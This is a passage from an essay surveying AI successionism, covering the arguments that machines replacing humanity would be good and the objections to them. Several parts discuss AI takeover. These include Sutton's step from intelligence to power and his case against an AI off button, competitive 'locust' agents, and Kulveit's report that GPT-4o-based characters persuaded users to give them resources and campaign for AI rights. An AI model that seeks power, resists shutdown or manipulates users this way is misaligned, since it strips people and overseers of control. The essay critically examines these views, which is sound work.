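Copying a person faithfully could also be expensive. Carlsmith's best guess was that doing the brain's tasks takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^18 for a simple simulation of its neurons and 10^22 for a detailed one. If 10^15 FLOP/s costs $2 an hour, a machine that only does the brain's tasks costs $2 an hour, the simple upload $2,000 and the detailed one $20 million. Cheaper computing would reduce all three prices without changing their ratios. If Seth is right that the fine details of cells matter, a faithful upload would have to be closer to the detailed simulation. Its owners would have a strong reason to simplify it, and if it kept talking and working as before, nobody could easily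 tell when they had removed something that mattered.

An upload that had to earn its living could therefore find it very hard to stay both competitive and the same person. One with savings could refuse the edits and run slowly, as Hanson expects retired ems to do. At a thousandth of normal speed, the $2,000-an-hour upload would cost $2 an hour, but it would experience only one year for every thousand that passed outside. It could also live on the earnings of edited copies, if they still wanted to support it. Like a biological pensioner, it would then depend on much faster minds to respect its property.

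## The case that replacement by machines would be good

Successionists hold that succession by suitable machines would be good or should be welcomed, so they care less whether anyone keeps up by uploading. Some would also accept replacement, which leaves no biological humans. Successionists tend to give several reasons at once. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, gave three within a few minutes of a 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*. He said that succession is inevitable, that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring, and that the arrival of AIs is a great transition from the point of view of the universe. These reasons depend on different premises, so an objection can defeat one without affecting the others.

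### Machines as children

Moravec's *Mind Children* takes its title from the argument that machines are humanity's descendants. He expected them to leave one day to seek their own fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". In *Robot* (1999) he advised people to give the machines every advantage, and to bow out when they had nothing more to contribute. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, asked in a 1994 Scientific American article whether robots would inherit the Earth, and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children".

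The argument has two premises:

1. Machines that carry on human culture are humanity's children.
2. Parents should be glad when their children take their place.

If both are true, people should be glad when machines take theirs.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defends a literal version of the claim about children. He argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the things it causes that resemble it and tend to cause more like themselves. Genes are only one way to pass on a resemblance, and human evolution has long depended more on culture. AI systems already inherit much of that culture, so he counts them as descendants. He adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

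This definition covers far more than children. Hanson accepts that a kicked pebble that knocks another one forward has a descendant, and that a novel can be its author's descendant. Nobody thinks people should make way for pebbles or novels, so being a descendant in this sense doesn't entitle something to replace anyone. One reader objected that people care about particular people and about humanity, and seldom about descendants as such. Hanson does rank descendants, and thinks those most worth indulging include the ones that least harm other descendants. That condition counts against replacement, because people already have human descendants, and machines that took the Earth from them would harm them.

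The premise about parents has problems too. Children share their parents' needs and grow up among the people they will succeed, so parents have some reason to expect them to hold familiar values. Even so, Patel pointed out that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis, although Nazis were human. Parents also usually die of old age or illness whether or not they have children, so the children fill places that would have been empty anyway. Parents who are proud to have their children take over from them may feel quite differently about children who force them out.

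Sutton compared AI to children to argue against controlling it. He asked David Price, who was interviewing him for a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces the exchange. Nobody would want such a button, partly because a child is a person with a right to live, and whether any AI has that right is disputed. Another reason is that the police can usually restrain a child who grows up to be dangerous, since that adult is one person among billions. It may be impossible to restrain a machine stronger than everyone combined.

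These objections do not refute a milder form of the argument. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such offspring could give human lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after today's people are dead. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that much of what people do would seem pointless to them if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. A cancer researcher, for example, may not expect to live to see a cure, but still works for the patients who will. If people were dying out anyway, machines that carried on their projects would be some comfort. But this argument only supports having artificial offspring as well as human ones, not preferring a future without humans.

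### The claim that succession is inevitable

Sutton told Patel that he had a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. He described all four steps as "clear and sure to happen".

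Even if each step is likely, the conclusion may not be. If each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it falls to about 41 per cent. A 41 per cent chance of losing control of the future would be very serious, but it would not make that loss inevitable.

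Each step is open to doubt. Countries can agree to a restriction without a world government, as they did over chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Finding out how intelligence works could take centuries. Sutton himself thinks that large language models, today's leading AI systems, are a dead end because they imitate people and don't learn from the results of their own actions. Developers might also build machines that are superhuman at chemistry or engineering but have no goals that would lead them to seek property or office.

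Sutton's fourth step, from intelligence to power, is the most important, because without it superhuman machines could remain advisers. At an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of what Sutton said but objected to equating intelligence with dominance. Among people, intelligence and power are fairly loosely connected. The best mathematicians don't run governments, and most of them work for somebody less good at mathematics. The connection is much closer between species. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions. If machines surpass people in intelligence by as much as people surpass gorillas, Sutton's fourth step is plausible for any machines that seek resources.

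Even if all four steps are true, it doesn't follow that people should welcome succession, because something can be inevitable and still be bad. Every patient eventually dies, but doctors still treat them because it matters when and how they die. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man who works on building AI at one of the big laboratories. He saw no alternative to permanent rule by AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. That is close to Sutton's conclusion, but he said, "It's not my preferred outcome."

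Although Sutton considers succession inevitable, he told Patel that some forms of it would be bad, and he gave a separate reason for being proud of it: people, animals and plants are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, while AIs are designed, so their makers can understand them and change them deliberately. Sutton ranks the arrival of designed beings with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe.

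This describes today's AI poorly, because developers train large networks on data and often can't explain how those networks reach their answers. A later stage also isn't always better, since the stars burning out and leaving only cold dust would be a new stage too. Sutton also said he was open to change because he thinks the present situation is pretty bad and humanity's record is not very good. Patel, who accepted all four steps, replied that someone in Russia in the early 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was ruling badly, but should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting a revolution.

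Sutton replied that people should try to make the future good, but should avoid feeling entitled to have it their way because they were here first. He also said that change should be voluntary. This is an important concession, because change is voluntary only if people can refuse it. If succession will happen whatever they want, their consent can't make it acceptable.

### More and better lives from the same resources

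Derek Shiller's argument doesn't depend on machines being children or on their success being inevitable. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should bring about their own extinction once they can create beings with much better lives. His argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant feature of natural ones, such as consciousness, love or creativity.
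2. They will be able to leave out most of what makes human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Artificial beings will make more efficient use of land, energy and materials than people do.
4. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations when it costs them comparatively little, even if this changes who those generations are.

He does not want anyone to be killed or forced to take part. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he leaves open whether people have a duty to do it, and says that a right to reproductive freedom might allow anyone to refuse.

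An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Zero stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, and an average human life is worth 50. The same resources can support one of three populations:

| Population | Number | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 50 | 400 billion | 50 |
| Machines with excellent lives | 40 billion | 80 | 3,200 billion | 80 |
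| Machines with barely good lives | 100 billion | 10 | 1,000 billion | 10 |

The total view ranks outcomes by the total amount of welfare, so it favours either machine population over humans, and the one with excellent lives most of all. The average view ranks them by how good the average life is. It also puts the machines with excellent lives first, but it ranks humans well above the machines with barely good ones. The total view can prefer a huge number of lives that are hardly worth living to a smaller number of very good ones, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Shiller avoids this problem by assuming that the machines would live better than people, and on fewer resources.

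On person-affecting views, even excellent machine lives would not make replacement good, because an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Suppose that each of the eight billion people alive today would lose 2 points of welfare because they wanted grandchildren and could not have them, for a combined loss of 16 billion points. The 40 billion machines would not be worse off if nobody made them, because they would never exist. Replacement would therefore harm people and prevent no harm to anyone. If nobody alive minded, there would be nothing wrong with replacement on this view, but no reason for it either.

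On the total view, a loss of 16 billion hardly matters, because the machines would have 2,800 billion more welfare than the humans they replaced, 175 times the loss. So the result depends much less on how much people would mind than on whether the fact that a new life would be good is a reason to create it.

Shiller's defence of his fourth premise starts from climate change. Most people think it is wrong to heat the planet for a small gain today. But a policy on that scale affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people born under it would not have existed otherwise. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, and on a strict person-affecting view it has not wronged them. This is the non-identity problem. Shiller argues that anyone who rejects this result must care how good future lives are, whoever lives them. He finds no clear difference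 between lowering the welfare of future generations and declining to raise it.

One possible difference is that creating a miserable life wrongs the person who has to live it, while not creating a happy life wrongs nobody. Many people believe something like this, and it explains why a couple may decide not to have a child they know would be happy. But it doesn't explain the climate case, where the future lives are worse but still worth living. Shiller also replies that nearly every large policy harms some future people, so giving no weight to future benefits would rule out almost all of them. This is a good argument for giving those benefits some weight, but it doesn't show that people must give up having their own descendants to provide them. For someone whose life centres on a family or a nation, that may be a significant loss.

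The assumption that machines would be free of human vices looks weaker now than it did in 2017. Shiller imagined designers choosing each trait, but developers now train AI largely on what people have written, which includes cruelty and deceit. This also puts his argument in conflict with the one about children, because machines that inherit more from people have a better claim to be their descendants, but there is less reason to expect them to lack human faults.

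His argument also depends on the machines being conscious. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that they were, the expected welfare of the 40 billion machines would be 320 billion, less than that of the humans. In this example, replacement produces more expected welfare only if the chance is above 12.5 per cent.

Shiller answers three other objections himself:

- **Lives may need difficulty and failure to be good.** He replies that designers could give artificial beings as much of either as was good for them, and that human life is unlikely to contain exactly the right amount by luck.
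- **Medicine could improve people instead.** He thinks it will probably be easier to design good lives from the start than to repair bodies that evolution shaped for survival, and human bodies would still need food and space.
- **Humans add to the world's variety.** He replies that artificial beings could vary much more than people do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

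By allowing those small communities, he accepts that human extinction isn't essential to his aim. Machines also wouldn't be limited to the Earth's resources. The planet receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines in space that captured a thousandth of that light would have about two million times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Vast numbers of machines could have excellent lives without anyone giving up the planet. Someone who cared only about maximizing total welfare would still want the Earth's resources for machines, but Shiller's point about scarcity would matter much less to everyone else.

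Shiller suggests that readers who can't accept his conclusion might treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. In a footnote, he says he finds a stronger thesis about as plausible, namely that people should end all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial beings too. Some readers will take that as further evidence that one of the assumptions is wrong.

### The charge of speciesism

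According to the physicist Max Tegmark, the Google co-founder Larry Page once argued passionately that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Tegmark described the conversation, in which Page was arguing with Elon Musk, in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates it to 2015 and reports that Page accused Musk of "speciesism". The British psychologist Richard Ryder had coined the word in 1970 for prejudice against animals, by analogy with racism and sexism. Page has not published a full version of his argument, but the charge can only support replacement if all of these claims are true:

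1. A being's species, or the material it is made of, is not in itself a reason to give its interests less weight.
2. The machines have interests, and these matter as much as people's do.
3. Those who prefer a human future have no better reason than species.
4. Giving the machines' interests equal weight means letting them take over.

Philosophers who defend animals usually accept the first claim, though Bernard Williams argued that people may be partial to their own kind. The second claim requires that the machines exist and that they are conscious or matter morally for some other reason. A couple who decide against a third child aren't prejudiced against that child, since there is nobody for them to treat unfairly. Likewise, people who decide not to build superhuman machines don't discriminate against them.

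Some reasons for preferring a human future also don't depend on species. People alive today have homes, plans and families, and a right not to be killed, which they would still have if they were made of silicon. If conscious machines had settled the Earth and people wanted to replace them, the machines could object on the same grounds.

The claim that machines should take over is the weakest. Treating strangers' interests as equal to one's own doesn't require giving them one's house. In Tegmark's account, Page wanted to let the best minds win. But if better minds have a stronger claim to the future, then clever people have a stronger claim than everyone else, and few opponents of prejudice would accept that. The successionist could reply that machines should take over because there would be more of them or because they would have better lives. That is Shiller's argument, and it doesn't depend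 on the charge of speciesism.

The charge is much stronger against mistreating conscious machines that already exist. If a machine can suffer, running on silicon is a poor excuse for making it suffer. Someone can accept this and still want people to remain in charge of the Earth.

Some successionists go further and treat a preference for people as a kind of illness. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price that some AI researchers think a "reprehensible mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI. He had also heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes people too committed to the human species. Having children probably does affect what people want for the future, as does a career spent building AI, but neither influence shows who is right.

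### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises events about life after humanity, wants to create a "worthy successor" to humanity, not just any powerful machine. He defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself", according to a 2025 Wired report on one of his events, extracted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

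Wired reported that Faggella thinks such a machine must be conscious and must have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and to produce new kinds of experience. He thinks most of what could be valuable in the universe is undiscovered, and that people may be unable to discover it. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, discusses another of Faggella's terms, "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean roughly the spark of life. Shapiro once held a view similar to Faggella's but no longer does.

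These requirements rule out many possible successors. A machine that filled the galaxy with factories but felt nothing would not meet them, because consciousness would have ended with people. Neither would a conscious machine that repeated a single pleasure forever. Faggella said at his New York event that humanity is carrying a flame and might not be the best torch for it. He thinks an AI that killed everyone and then let the flame go out would be a disaster, and he has called the current race to build AI reckless.

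Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon in 2022, puts far less emphasis on choosing the right successor. Verdon describes it as faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and thinks people should help by developing AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning living bodies. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, accelerationists argue that people will learn what AI does only by building it. Faggella could regard a quick transition to the wrong machines as the worst possible outcome, while an accelerationist who trusts the process has less reason to inspect the machines it produces.

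That trust depends on assuming that more intelligence would be good, as well as that the universe tends to produce it. The universe also tends to produce burnt-out stars, and nobody thinks people should speed that up. The process could also select for something other than what people value, such as rapid copying.

Faggella's position is easier to defend because it allows for failure, but his test would be very hard to apply, and nobody could correct a mistake after the handover. People can't yet tell whether a machine is conscious, and they may be poor judges of a mind much wiser than their own. A very persuasive machine could make them glad to hand over power whether or not it deserved it. People also disagree with one another, and if 60 per cent gladly preferred the machine and 40 per cent did not, it is unclear why the majority should be allowed to give away the future of the rest.

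Even a machine that passed the test might not need to replace anyone, and the better it was, the harder it would be to explain why humans should have to die out for it to succeed. A machine morally better than people would presumably be reluctant to take their planet against their wishes. If it were also far more capable, it could look for new kinds of value elsewhere and leave them alone.

### How many people hold these views

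Vox's reporter attended Faggella's symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, along with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued there that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company said he didn't mind if humans failed to survive, because AI systems had learnt from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

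Vox concluded that successionism is no longer a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The reporting is good evidence that some people inside leading companies hold this view, but weak evidence of how many do. About 100 people attended Faggella's earlier event in San Francisco, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025). People who accept an invitation to discuss a worthy successor are more likely than their colleagues to want one. Some guests in New York hoped to merge with machines and did not call themselves successionists.

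Price called successionists "cheerful apocalyptics" and described theirs as a niche position with influential believers. Lanier also told him that the few people who hold it "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Sutton is the clearest example. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA and thought it would be all right if people really were holding the universe back. The headline of Landymore's report on the essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, goes too far, because Sutton spoke openly and described an outcome he could accept rather than one he hoped for.

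Other well-known people have associated themselves with e/acc, but this is weak evidence that they want machines to replace people. According to Vox, the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. The New Atlantis reports that the movement also attracted technologists who have nothing to do with AI and mainly resent public hostility to their industry. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* finds the movement's vision of the future almost identical to that of effective altruism, many of whose members want AI development to slow down.

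Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that people could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman preferred merging. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that merging would still end the human species, since the people who merged would become digital minds. Whether those people would survive the change depends on what uploading preserves.

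Musk used the same image on 5 October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That reading is natural, but Musk has also argued for merging with machines, and one post isn't enough to tell which he wants.

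Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the word "successionism" hides a much more common view. Torres says many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate machines but want to become posthumans themselves, and expect posthumans to take over from biological people. If they count as supporters of replacement, support is considerably wider than the attendance at Faggella's events suggests, and includes people who expect to live for ever as well as people who are content to die out.

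No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers or the public whether they would welcome replacement by machines, though large surveys have asked AI researchers how likely human extinction is. The closest figure comes from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, who wrote in 2023 about the AI professionals with whom he had discussed extinction. He recalled that more than 5 per cent had argued that human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and about another 5 per cent that it would be good. These were private conversations and not a random sample, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

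## The case that it would be bad, and the views on which it depends

By Critch's rough count, about nine in ten of the AI professionals he had talked to did not defend human extinction. People who reject replacement do so for different reasons, and each reason rules out different futures. Someone who objects only to killing would not object if people died out by choice. Someone who cares only whether the future contains happy minds might welcome machine successors that were happy but dread ones that were not.

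### Harm to the living

Replacing humans with machines could kill people who want to live. This objection does not depend on a theory of what makes the future valuable, and it applies even if the machines are better than people in every way.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet heading for Earth. Intercepted messages show that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. They are more advanced than people, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Larry Page would want the humans to win. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which side is more advanced.

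Successionists rarely propose killing anyone, so a more practical question is who may impose a risk of death on others. If a company released a system with a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million. A doctor may not enrol a patient in a dangerous trial without the patient's consent, however many other doctors approve. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers in San Francisco, told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that the public is right to think some people in Silicon Valley are gambling with its future. She said ordinary people have no leverage over the gamble.

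The usual reply is that every large technology endangers people who never agreed to it, and that unanimous consent is impossible. If 99.9 per cent of people accepted a plan, eight million would still refuse. Societies deal with this through votes and compensation. For example, a government may knock down someone's house to build a railway if it pays for the house. But no vote entitles it to kill the owner, who could not be compensated afterwards. So the reply is fairly good when people stand to lose their jobs, but much weaker when they could lose their lives. Even for jobs, money may not replace what people lose. Sun said that a guaranteed income excites many researchers but is very unpopular with the American public, because most people want to work.

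Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would mostly require force or trickery. A slow, voluntary fall in births would be an exception. Alexander imagines a version in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while people on Earth die out, perhaps because they find sex robots more fun than real relationships. Everyone alive gets a full life, and children who are never conceived don't exist to be harmed.

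There could still be some harm to the living if Samuel Scheffler is right that much of what people do would seem pointless without a future for humanity. He concluded that, in some ways, the birth of future people matters more to us than our own survival. A slow decline would be much gentler than a sudden end, because most people who lived through it would have younger people around them all their lives, but it would be hardest on the last generations.

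People's free choices can also combine to produce a result that none of them chose. Every young person who leaves a shrinking village for the city may be better off, although all of them would have preferred the school and the shop to stay open. Every couple might want humanity to continue and still have only one child, since their own decision hardly affects the total. And if companies designed artificial companions to keep people at home and paying, it would be hard to call the resulting fall in births voluntary.

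These are reasons to examine how people came to stop having children. If a well-informed humanity discussed the matter for a century and still had too few children to sustain itself, the objection from harm would barely apply, and anyone who still thought the outcome bad would need a different reason.

### A future with nobody to enjoy it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, gives such a reason in *Value is Fragile*. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come reliably and in detail from human morality. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't imagine and whose life stories he couldn't follow. But he thinks such a galaxy will exist only if somebody who wants it has the power to bring it about.

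Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that lack just one human value. A mind without boredom might find a single excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted good feelings but didn't care what they were about might always feel as if it had just helped a friend, without having helped anyone. A mind that valued everything except experience would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible. Losing some values would only make the future worse, but he argues that there is more than one whose loss alone would ruin it.

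In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a society richer and more intricate than any on Earth today, but with nobody conscious in it. It would do very well by the usual economic measures, but he compared it to a Disneyland without children. Competition could produce such a society if unconscious workers cost less than conscious ones. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, compares consciousness in such an economy to holidays at an extremely demanding firm, which gives its staff as few holidays as it can.

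The argument from fragility has two weaknesses. First, Yudkowsky's examples mostly involve one mind with complete control that pushes a narrow goal to its limit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people expect so little from AIs with their own goals because they picture a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Systems trained on human writing may have more familiar goals, although familiar goals can still have bad results. Second, the argument may also count against futures run by other people. People's values differ, so if a small difference were enough to ruin everything, those futures would be nearly as bad. Defenders of the argument have to say which differences are harmless, and nobody has an accurate list yet.

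### What competition might preserve

A more hopeful reply is that competition will preserve some human values because they are useful. In the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge asks how human values might survive in a world of many competing AIs. Cooperation is the obvious candidate, since a trader who cheats every partner will soon have no one to trade with. Curiosity is another, because it leads to new inventions.

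Boredom is a good test of this reply. Suppose someone expects to eat out 1,000 times in one town. An efficient plan is to try perhaps 30 restaurants and then go to the best one for the other 970 meals. Yudkowsky expects most possible machines to behave like this. They would explore for as long as it was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. People want some variety even when it isn't useful, which he attributes to an accident of evolution.

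But restaurants close, and better ones open. If its rivals kept changing their methods, a machine would have to keep exploring to avoid falling behind. It might not enjoy novelty for its own sake, but its world would still be full of new things. Carlsmith similarly suggests that a fiercely competitive future might be as varied and changeable as an ecosystem. The novelty would end if one machine defeated all its rivals and faced no further threats.

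Other values look harder to preserve. Alexander points out that even a paperclip maximizer would study physics. But music may be a side effect of how the human brain works, and a machine built for one purpose might have no use for it. Carlsmith thinks cooperation might survive to some extent, but adds that a reason to be nice to useful partners isn't a reason to be nice to the weak, who would include people who could no longer compete.

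Consciousness is the largest uncertainty. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether every mind clever enough to model itself and the world would be conscious. If every such mind would be, competition could not produce the society Bostrom describes, in which no one is conscious. If intelligence doesn't require consciousness, and consciousness uses extra resources, competition might remove it without anyone noticing.

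### Preferring one's own kind

Yudkowsky would accept successors of any shape if they had inherited enough of human values. Other people would object even to good successors. Nina Panickssery wrote in her 2025 essay *Why I am not a successionist* that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological bodies. She opposes succession anyway, because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to randomly chosen people with similar traits. Most parents would refuse to exchange their son for a kinder and cleverer boy, and wouldn't feel they had to prove that their son was better.

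*The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the usual case for slowing AI is presented as being about everyone's welfare but depends on a hidden preference for the human species. Someone who agrees with Panickssery can reply that they do have this preference and that there is nothing wrong with it.

Bernard Williams gave the fullest philosophical defence in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He argued that the universe has no point of view from which people are important or unimportant. People matter to people, and every judgement about importance comes from somebody. He imagined benevolent aliens who are better than humans at running peaceful societies and would painlessly remove whatever in human culture got in the way. He thought the real question was "Which side are you on?", and that anyone who tried to decide impartially whether to resist the aliens would have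 missed it.

On Scheffler's account, partiality towards humanity is also tied to most other things people care about. Someone who loves a language, a sport or a style of cooking usually wants it to continue after they die, which requires people to carry it on. Machines could play better cricket than any human team, but the quality of the cricket is probably not why a member of a village club hopes it will still be there in a century.

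The serious objection to this is that segregationists also claimed to prefer their own kind. Williams answered that racists seldom treated race as a sufficient reason in itself, and relied instead on false claims about other people's intelligence or character. By contrast, "there's a human being in there" is enough to explain why someone ran into a burning house. I don't find this fully convincing, because some racists did treat race as enough, and a reason isn't good just because nearly everybody accepts it.

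It is better to judge partiality by what people use it to justify. A woman may leave her house to her daughter, but she may not burn down the neighbours' house to improve her daughter's view. Even ethnic partiality can be acceptable by this standard. Few people object when a small nation spends its own money to keep its language alive, or when a people resists an invader, but many do object when a majority uses its ethnicity to deny others a vote. By the same standard, people may keep the Earth and decline to build their own replacements, but they may not enslave or torment conscious machines that already exist.

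The argument from partiality has limits when people draw the line at their own kind. It would equally justify machines in preferring their own kind and keeping whatever they owned, so it is little help to people who have already lost their share of resources. It also weakens over time, since humans in 10,000 years might have little in common with anyone alive now, though Panickssery allows for very gradual change if each generation endorses the next. And partiality permits people to favor humanity more than it obliges them to. It explains why someone may mourn a voluntary end to humanity, as the last speaker of a language might mourn the language, but a person who doesn't share the attachment isn't mistaken.

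### Why the belief might spread even if it were false

Kulveit tries to explain why people become successionists. He treats ideas as spreading or dying out according to how well they suit the people who hold them, and he asks what need successionism meets. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet nearly everyone wants to see themselves as a hero. Progress in AI also threatens to make human achievements irrelevant, which is sad to think about and conflicts with the familiar lesson that technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all this discomfort by making AI builders heroes who are on the right side of history and have a good future ahead. Milder ideas can do the same, such as the belief that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

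Kulveit argues that people build such an ideology from existing ideas and attitudes, including disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the image of AIs as children, and the belief that history has a direction. AI systems may also help to spread it. Chatbot characters that claim to be conscious attract protectors, though companies have an incentive to discourage such claims and often train their systems to deny being conscious. Kulveit notes that some characters based on GPT-4o persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. He warns against mistaking a machine's skill at persuasion for progress in moral philosophy.

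Sun's interviews partly fit this account. She asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost none had any idea what to say. They described the times as scary but kept building AI. But one influential man told her he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. That sounds like curiosity rather than an attempt to relieve guilt. Sun said she did not think such views were common in the AI companies.

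One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The reader added that somebody could write much the same essay about AI safety, because people who fear catastrophe get to feel that they know a terrible secret and might save the world. The objection is fair, and Kulveit leaves most of his direct arguments to an appendix.

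The account can still lower a reader's confidence, because it is a reason to give less weight to other people's agreement. Suppose a thoughtful person would come to accept successionism 30 per cent of the time if it were right and 10 per cent of the time if it were wrong. A reader who thinks it 50 per cent likely to be right, and learns that one such person accepts it, should move to 75 per cent. If the wish to feel heroic raises the 10 per cent to 25, the reader should move only to about 55. So the number of clever people in AI companies who believe in succession is poor evidence that they are right. Shiller's four premises are unaffected, because anyone can check them without knowing why he believes them.

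In his appendix, Kulveit also says that successionists often defend the easy claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then write as if they had shown the much bolder claim that the forms likely to happen by default are good. He suggests that people should first become wiser, individually and together, and only then make any decision about a handover.

### Views that depend on the successor

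Several writers try to say which successors would be acceptable, rather than arguing for or against succession in general. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked when an unaligned AI would be worth having. He calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what the people in charge of it want. By his definition, an AI is a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI 100, a good successor has to be worth at least 90. He tentatively guessed that unaligned AI in general was worth 25, and said further thought might move his estimate down to 0 or above 90.

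Christiano distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it would do anything good with the universe, two questions that people often confuse. A conscious machine could deserve protection from suffering and still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. He thinks comparing AI to a company is as apt as comparing it to a child, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of some goal that evolved from profit. He also worries that developers could make such a machine seem more human than humans, so that people who doubted it would look like moral monsters.

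He does think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His strangest example is a simulated civilisation that evolves roughly as ours did. Its creators would test whether its members would be generous to another civilisation in the same position, and give it control only if they would. He admits this is wildly impractical. He sees a good successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard. Even if people had one ready, he would still rather they built an aligned AI, because they could then take their time before making an irreversible choice.

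Alexander would want humanity's successors to be conscious, to exist as separate individuals rather than as one hive mind, and to care about things like art, science and philosophy. He would be most willing to accept replacement by machines that didn't take over by force. He expects the default outcome to lie somewhere between a lively robot civilisation and a cloud of paperclip-making nanobots, and he doesn't think successors he would be comfortable with will appear unless people work to create them.

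Carlsmith asks whether successors with good values would keep their position. He agrees that biological humans will be uncompetitive at almost all work in the long run, but argues that even if machines did everything, their work could still serve human values. For example, when parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but its purpose comes from the parents' values.

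Christiano had earlier proposed a reason for hope, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Like the patient agents in Shulman's argument, a kind agent can copy how a ruthless rival gains resources, then use them for its own ends. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. He imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, which on a journey of 100 million years would put them about a million years ahead. Agents that wanted the galaxy for anything else couldn't copy them without destroying what they wanted. They couldn't make a deal either, because locusts don't see the waste as a loss. Kind agents might have other handicaps too, such as refusing to lie or having fragile humans to protect.

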